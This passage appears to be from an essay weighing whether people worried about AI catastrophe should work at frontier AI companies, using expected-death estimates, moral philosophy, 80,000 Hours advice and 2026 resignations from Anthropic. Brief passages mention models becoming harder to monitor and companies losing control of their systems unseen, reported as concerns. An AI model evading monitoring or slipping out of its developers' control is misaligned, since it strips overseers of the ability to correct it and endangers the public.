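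If people who favour a capability project typically overestimate its safety benefit threefold, then under this standard they should go ahead only when their estimate of g is at least three times k × δ. The safety researcher from the earlier example saves seven hours of alignment work and speeds AI up by at most 21 minutes, a ratio of 20 to 1, so she passes easily. If a speedup does ten times as much harm as an equal gain in safety research does good, as Christiano guessed, the ratio falls to 2 to 1 and she fails. She would still pass if she sped AI up by only two minutes. Nobody has measured how biased such estimates are, and people who oppose capability work may be biased too.

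### The people harmed by a refusal

Glover names the wish to keep out of wrongdoing after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but doubts that they always act rightly, because other people often suffer as a result. If Jim simply can't bring himself to shoot, he shows a good trait that has too much power over him. If he refuses in order to protect his integrity, and nineteen people die whom he could have saved, Glover thinks he cares too much about his own virtue.

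Glover also denies that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a moral feeling. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what the experiments do for medicine, and decide that the reaction was too strong. An engineer who recoils from working at a frontier AI company can examine that feeling in the same way. She may find that it reflects a sound judgement about the company, or only a dislike of being associated with it.

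If she turns down a safety job because she thinks the company is tainted, and has no equally useful work elsewhere, alignment research loses about seven hours. Her refusal raises the risk by about 0.0015 of a percentage point, or roughly 125,000 expected deaths among people alive now, even after subtracting the effect of the largest speedup she might have caused. That figure depends on the illustrative assumptions, above all that her research would save useful work. The same assumptions favour refusing the capability job.

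A follower of Williams can answer that the engineer would not be killing those 125,000 people, since any catastrophe would come from what the companies chose to build. Williams also thought it might matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him, while other victims are hypothetical or far away. But the people at risk from AI include the engineer's own family and colleagues. Someone who thinks Jim should shoot to save nineteen people will find it hard to explain why the engineer should refuse a job in which she would harm nobody directly and might save far more people.

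## Making the judgement in three cases

A capability engineer, a safety researcher and a founder can each estimate the effect of their choice from the same assumptions. They all assume that very capable AI arrives in four years, that the risk of catastrophe is 52 per cent, and that each extra year lowers this risk by 2 percentage points. They also assume that the exponent λ is 0.5 and that a catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people alive.

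### The capability engineer

With a share of 1 in 10,000 and replacement of 0.8, the engineer brings AI forward by

0.5 × 1/10,000 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.00004 of a year,

which is 21 minutes, and adds 0.00008 of a percentage point to the risk, or 8 in 10 million.

Multiplying that by 8.2 billion people gives about 6,600 expected deaths, while earlier arrival averts about 1,200. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

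| What changes | Speedup | Deaths added | Deaths averted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 minutes | 6,600 | 1,200 | 5,400 more deaths |
| λ is 0.2 | 8 minutes | 2,600 | 500 | 2,100 more deaths |
| Replacement is 0.5 | 53 minutes | 16,400 | 3,000 | 13,400 more deaths |
| The risk is 7 per cent | 21 minutes | 6,600 | 2,300 | 4,300 more deaths |
| An extra year lowers the risk by 0.2 points | 21 minutes | 660 | 1,200 | About 500 fewer deaths |

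Changing λ, her share of the field, the time remaining or the replacement rate alters the deaths added and the deaths averted in the same proportion, so none of these can turn a harmful job into a good one unless her replacement would have got more done than she does. Changing k, the value of an extra year, can make a harmful job good. With a 52 per cent risk, she saves more people alive today than she kills if k is below the mortality break-even of 0.36 of a point. The break-even never rises above 0.76 however low the risk is, so someone who puts k at 2 should expect the job to do harm whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

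Her answer therefore depends on k, which nobody has measured.

### The safety researcher

A safety researcher at the same company is one of 1,000 people working on safety. That is twice as many as in the earlier example, but she is also harder to replace. 80,000 Hours points out that safety jobs at frontier companies can be very hard to fill, so suppose other people would have supplied only half of her contribution. She saves

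0.5 × 1/1,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.001 of a year

of alignment work, or about nine hours.

She also speeds AI up a little. A capability engineer who was equally hard to replace would bring AI forward by 53 minutes. If safety researchers have a tenth of that effect, as Christiano guessed, she brings it forward by about five minutes.

In the alignment model, saving an hour of alignment work lowers the risk by as much as delaying AI for an hour. Her nine hours lower it by 0.002 of a percentage point, which averts about 164,000 expected deaths. The five-minute speedup adds about 1,600 deaths and averts about 300. On net, she saves about 163,000 people in expectation.

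These changes would reverse the result:

| What changes | When the job starts to do harm |
|---|---|
| Her side effect on capability | She speeds AI up by more than nine hours |
| The usefulness of her research | Less than 1 per cent of it helps to align very capable AI |
| The same, if a speedup does ten times as much harm as an equal gain in alignment does good | Less than 10 per cent of it helps |
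| Her effect on a company decision worth half a percentage point | She makes the right choice less likely by more than 1 in 250 |

The last row could apply if managers use a safety team's existence to argue that a release is safe enough. But her answer depends mainly on whether her research will still be useful for very capable AI. She could underestimate her side effect a hundredfold and still do good. The one per cent standard can be harder to meet than it sounds, because research often either carries over to stronger models or is of no use for them at all.

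### The founder

The founder's company supplies 10 per cent of the field's effort, with replacement of 0.5, and rivals add another 10 per cent. She brings AI forward by

0.5 × 4 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3 of a year

and adds 0.6 of a percentage point to the risk. That is about 49 million expected deaths, compared with about 9 million that earlier arrival averts. To break even, she has to improve AI's direction by 0.6 of a point, or by 0.49 if she counts only people alive now.

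| What changes | Acceleration | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 year | 0.6 points |
| Rivals add no effort | 0.1 year | 0.2 points |
| Rivals add 20 per cent | 0.5 year | 1 point |
| Replacement is 0.8 | 0.24 year | 0.48 points |
| λ is 0.2 | 0.12 year | 0.24 points |
| An extra year lowers the risk by 1 point | 0.3 year | 0.3 points |

Her effect on rivals' safety decides the answer, because it makes the improvement she can achieve vary much more than the improvement she needs. In the earlier example, which put the total risk at 60 per cent, her own safer models removed 0.6 of a point and rivals who copied her removed another 2.7. But if competition from her company makes rivals' models 5 per cent more dangerous, she adds a net 2.1 points, before counting the acceleration. Each 1 per cent change in how dangerous rivals' models are changes the total risk by 0.54 of a point,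 nearly as much as her own models do.

Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, gives a mixed account of that effect in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He joined in October 2024 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research and helping to raise awareness of the risks. But he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He believes the company accelerated the race by advancing the frontier of AI and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. He also thinks it helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's (distillation). He does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

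His other criticism concerns how a founder estimates them. A company that justifies its own speed by saying that rivals can't be trusted has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. If it came to see them as more careful, the case for staying ahead would weaken. The founder would then be least willing to revise the estimate her decision depends on. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has also hampered cooperation on safety, a harm that the 0.6 of a point doesn't include.

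### What such small numbers can support

The 21-minute figure is the product of four uncertain inputs. If each were off by a factor of two and all the errors pushed the result in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as about 80 seconds or as high as nearly six hours. The engineer should therefore treat the 6,600 deaths as a rough estimate.

Comparisons between jobs are more reliable than the separate estimates. The safety researcher lowers the risk by about 25 times as much as the capability engineer raises it. If k were 1 instead of 2, both effects would halve and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would change if the safety field were larger, or if much of its research were useless.

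People can also mislead themselves by how they describe a result. On these assumptions, it is correct to say that the engineer has roughly a 1 in 1.25 million chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival, which sounds harmless, or that her job causes thousands of expected deaths, which sounds like a massacre. Neither description is enough to decide whether she may take the job, since there may be moral limits that don't depend on its effects.

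Very small numbers are also easy to outweigh with a guess. If the engineer believes she will raise the chance of one good company decision by 1 in 6,000, this cancels, in her estimate, all the harm from her capability work, but she cannot check a belief that precise. The same applies to the fear that her good reputation will make legislators slightly more trusting. She should give such influence weight only if she can describe how it would happen, for example through a meeting she will attend or a report she will sign.

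### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at frontier AI companies as "it's complicated". It thinks some people could do more good there than anywhere else. It favours work on technical safety, AI governance, the company's safety policies and information security, such as protecting models from theft. It advises against most other roles, including capability research, sales, fundraising and communications, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about its effect on the world.

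It thinks training larger models speeds AI up more than any other capability research, while adapting finished models and building products contributes less. It also thinks the quality of the company matters less for some roles than for others. For example, securing a powerful model is probably good even at an irresponsible company, but promoting that company is not.

The organisation is sceptical of the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the company is short of talent. The organisation also thinks replacement is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. An engineer who therefore sets replacement at zero would count her speedup as 105 minutes, which makes her capability job look five times worse. Setting it at zero would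 also double the value of the safety researcher's work, since the calculation assumed that others would have supplied half of it.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice. In 2023, it thought that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many roles doing so, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It rewrote its guide in 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned. The new version describes how OpenAI's board fired Altman for alleged dishonesty and how he regained control after employees threatened to leave. It also describes how senior safety staff left OpenAI, which reportedly had not given them the computing power it had promised.

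The guide draws on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts. For the first, it asked the 22 people it thought best informed whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. The 11 who replied disagreed with one another. Their answers are useful as a collection of arguments, but they can't show what most experts believe, because the organisation deliberately chose people with a range of views and half of them didn't reply.

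One respondent made a calculation much like the engineer's. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the field. The respondent thought the experience, connections and influence that a safety-minded person could gain were worth much more than that. They also thought that speeding AI up at that time did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being in a better position later. With a share of 1 in 6,000, the engineer's speedup would be 35 minutes instead of 21. The respondent excluded large actors, such as companies and funders, from the argument. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it completely.

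The guide's last substantial update was in August 2024, when it said very capable AI might arrive in the next few decades. With only four years left, there is much less time to use experience gained in a capability job. The organisation discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

### Checks before and after accepting

The first check is to compare the job with the best alternative. 80,000 Hours suggests government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, think tanks, academic groups and non-profits that test AI models. It notes that governments struggle to recruit because they can't match companies' pay, so a good applicant may be harder to replace in government.

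The safety researcher's decision depends more on what she could do elsewhere than on the five-minute side effect. A frontier company could give her stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. If she would save six hours of alignment work in an outside job, the company job adds a little over two and a half hours. If she could save the same nine hours outside without speeding AI up, joining the company would only add the five minutes of acceleration.

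Before starting, she should write down what would make her leave. A condition such as "if the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, since she will decide what it means after she has made friends there. A better condition describes an event that someone outside the company could recognise:

- The company drops a written safety commitment and doesn't replace it with one that is at least as strict.
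- Her manager moves her to work that mainly makes models more capable.
- Outside testers report that the company can't monitor a model reliably, and the company gives it more freedom anyway.

The second event is more likely than it may sound, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for safety jobs. One forum commenter proposed that employees publicly commit to yellow lines, which would make them seriously reconsider the job, and red lines, which would make them leave. Having both is useful because few single events justify resigning at once, and someone with only red lines may learn to ignore smaller warnings.

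Financial independence makes it possible to act on those conditions. In 2023, 80,000 Hours recommended saving enough to live on for at least 6 to 12 months. Someone who saves half of their take-home pay has a year's living costs after one year, while someone who saves a tenth needs nine years. Company shares are a poor substitute for savings because they lose value in the same circumstances that might make an employee want to resign. A government or an independent evaluator may also hesitate to hire a former employee who still has a stake in the company.

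She should also put review dates in her calendar, perhaps every six months, because a gradual change never produces an obvious moment to reconsider, and during a crisis she will be too busy. It helps to choose dates well away from bonuses and share vesting, when employees gain full rights to their shares. At each review, she can compare her work with what she expected to be doing, and list any decisions she has influenced.

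She should also record her estimate of the assumption that decides her case. For the capability engineer this is the value of an extra year, for the safety researcher the usefulness of her research, and for the founder the effect on rivals' safety. These estimates are the easiest to shift without noticing, because experience rarely contradicts them. If the engineer puts k at 2 when she joins and at 0.3 two years later, her estimates now imply that the job is beneficial rather than harmful for people alive today, and she should be able to say what she learned in between that justifies the change.

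### How the judgement goes wrong

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that nobody should work for a frontier company. A commenter who took no position on that conclusion identified two claims behind it. The first is that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will change their beliefs. The second is that they overestimate their influence on colleagues and underestimate their colleagues' influence on them.

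The commenter suspected that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. That is a good reason for a newcomer to doubt her plan to reform the company. She is one person among hundreds or thousands of colleagues, and her managers set her pay. But two colleagues can persuade each other of different things and both end up with more accurate beliefs, so one person's influence doesn't have to come at another's expense.

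Another commenter thought Elmore's advice was overstated and, taken literally, probably wrong and harmful. The safety researcher's figures support this criticism, because if she had no comparable job elsewhere, keeping her out of the company would mean nine fewer hours of alignment work. Elmore's argument is stronger as a reason to expect one's judgement to change. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted gave the same warning, and 80,000 Hours adds that staff at these companies are mostly honest but selected for their belief in the company's decisions.

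People who resist that influence can suffer for it. A reader of the guide described leading about 100 colleagues at a software company in an informal pay dispute. The personnel department then held intimidating meetings with the reader over trivial comments, and managers said there was no money for a promotion. The reader couldn't prove that this was retaliation but spoke up less afterwards. Another reader, who successfully reported a bullying manager at 23, called it the hardest thing they had ever done and left immediately afterwards. These stories come from other industries, but both readers found the experience very hard even though they succeeded.

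Zarkesh offers some direct evidence of drifting views. He had questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but writes that he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left. His biases were hard to recognise because the intelligent, well-meaning people around him shared them. He also found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse.

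This supports Elmore, though Zarkesh also changed his surroundings when he left. Over the next three months he had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, who may have influenced him as his former colleagues did. An employee can get some of the benefit of leaving without resigning by keeping close friends outside the industry. She can also explain any change of mind to someone who still holds her old view. If her best reason is that everyone at work sees it differently, she probably changed her mind without learning anything about AI.

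Conditions for leaving can also drift. Zarkesh describes three stages in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress there, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Someone who would never have joined at the third stage could have accepted each change because each was modest.

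An employee can detect this by checking when she rewrote a condition. If she changed it months before anything tested it, she may have thought of a better rule. If she changed it in the week the company broke it, she was probably looking for a reason to stay. Samin's complaint about Anthropic also applies to her if nearly all her changes loosen the conditions.

A third mistake is to take a capability job for the experience and then never use that experience for safety. Early in a career, what someone learns can matter more than the work they do, and few places teach as much about AI as a frontier company. But suppose the engineer spends two of the remaining four years on capability work before moving to safety. To match someone who did safety research from the start, she has to be twice as productive for the other two years. If she has only an even chance of ever moving, she has to be four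 times as productive.

The plan is easier to defend if no safety team will hire her yet. Two years of capability work bring AI forward by about 10 minutes, and two years of safety research afterwards save more than four hours of alignment work. For the plan to do more good than harm, she then needs only about a 4 per cent chance of moving to safety research, or about 40 per cent if a speedup does ten times as much harm as an equal gain in alignment does good. The clearest warning sign is that her planned date for moving passes before she has applied for any safety job.

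### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the statement Coxon posted. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called entering this race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

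He was optimistic that American companies would agree to slow down, because the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement more likely. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but not fake.

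Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares makes his warning more credible, because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Leaving then was probably also easier than it would have been after several years of vesting.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win continued, and he expected that pressure to lead companies to cut corners. An employee whose only condition for leaving was a broken safety rule would have stayed. His decision shows the value of adding conditions about where the company is heading, such as a decline in its ability to monitor its own models.

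Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. The two men can agree on the risk and both be making a reasonable choice, because their work differs. Coxon worked on pretraining, which is part of the research that 80,000 Hours expects to speed AI up most, while Hubinger leads alignment research. Their positions are roughly those of the capability engineer and the safety researcher.

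Newport responded more sceptically in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reason not to trust a forecast just because it comes from an insider. It has less bearing on Coxon's description of what his colleagues believed, which Hubinger confirmed.

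On the illustrative figures, losing one capability researcher delays AI by about 21 minutes. Coxon's statement, which had over 115 million views by the next day, probably had more effect. If it added a 1 in 6,000 chance of one decision worth half a percentage point, it achieved as much as the delay. Business Standard called his resignation the latest trigger for the debate about slowing down, and Amodei published his call for pacing four days after it. But Amodei gave other reasons for changing his position, and the timing alone is weak evidence that Coxon influenced him.

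Joe Benton, whom some news reports call Jon, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's statement became widely known. He explained his decision on 11 September. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. He did not single out Anthropic, though he thought the company had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

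Unlike Coxon, he was moving to another job in AI safety, at METR. He thought even holding progress at its current pace could be a success, and that engineers could build the tools to do it. Political will was missing, and so was legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to slow down together. He doubted the political will would appear while nobody outside the companies could see how fast AI was advancing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

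Benton wanted companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report incidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether they met minimum safety standards. The day after he published these proposals, Amodei committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman then pledged to match that commitment. This covered part of what Benton had asked for and created more demand for the kind of work he was about to do.

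His move shows how to compare a job with the best alternative. A researcher in his position might give up nine hours of alignment work by leaving a company's safety team. To make up for this loss, independent evaluation would have to raise the chance of a decision worth half a percentage point by about 1 in 250. That is a much higher standard than the capability engineer's 1 in 6,000, because the researcher gives up useful work. An evaluator whose findings can delay a dangerous release could plausibly meet it, but one whose reports companies can ignore probably could not.
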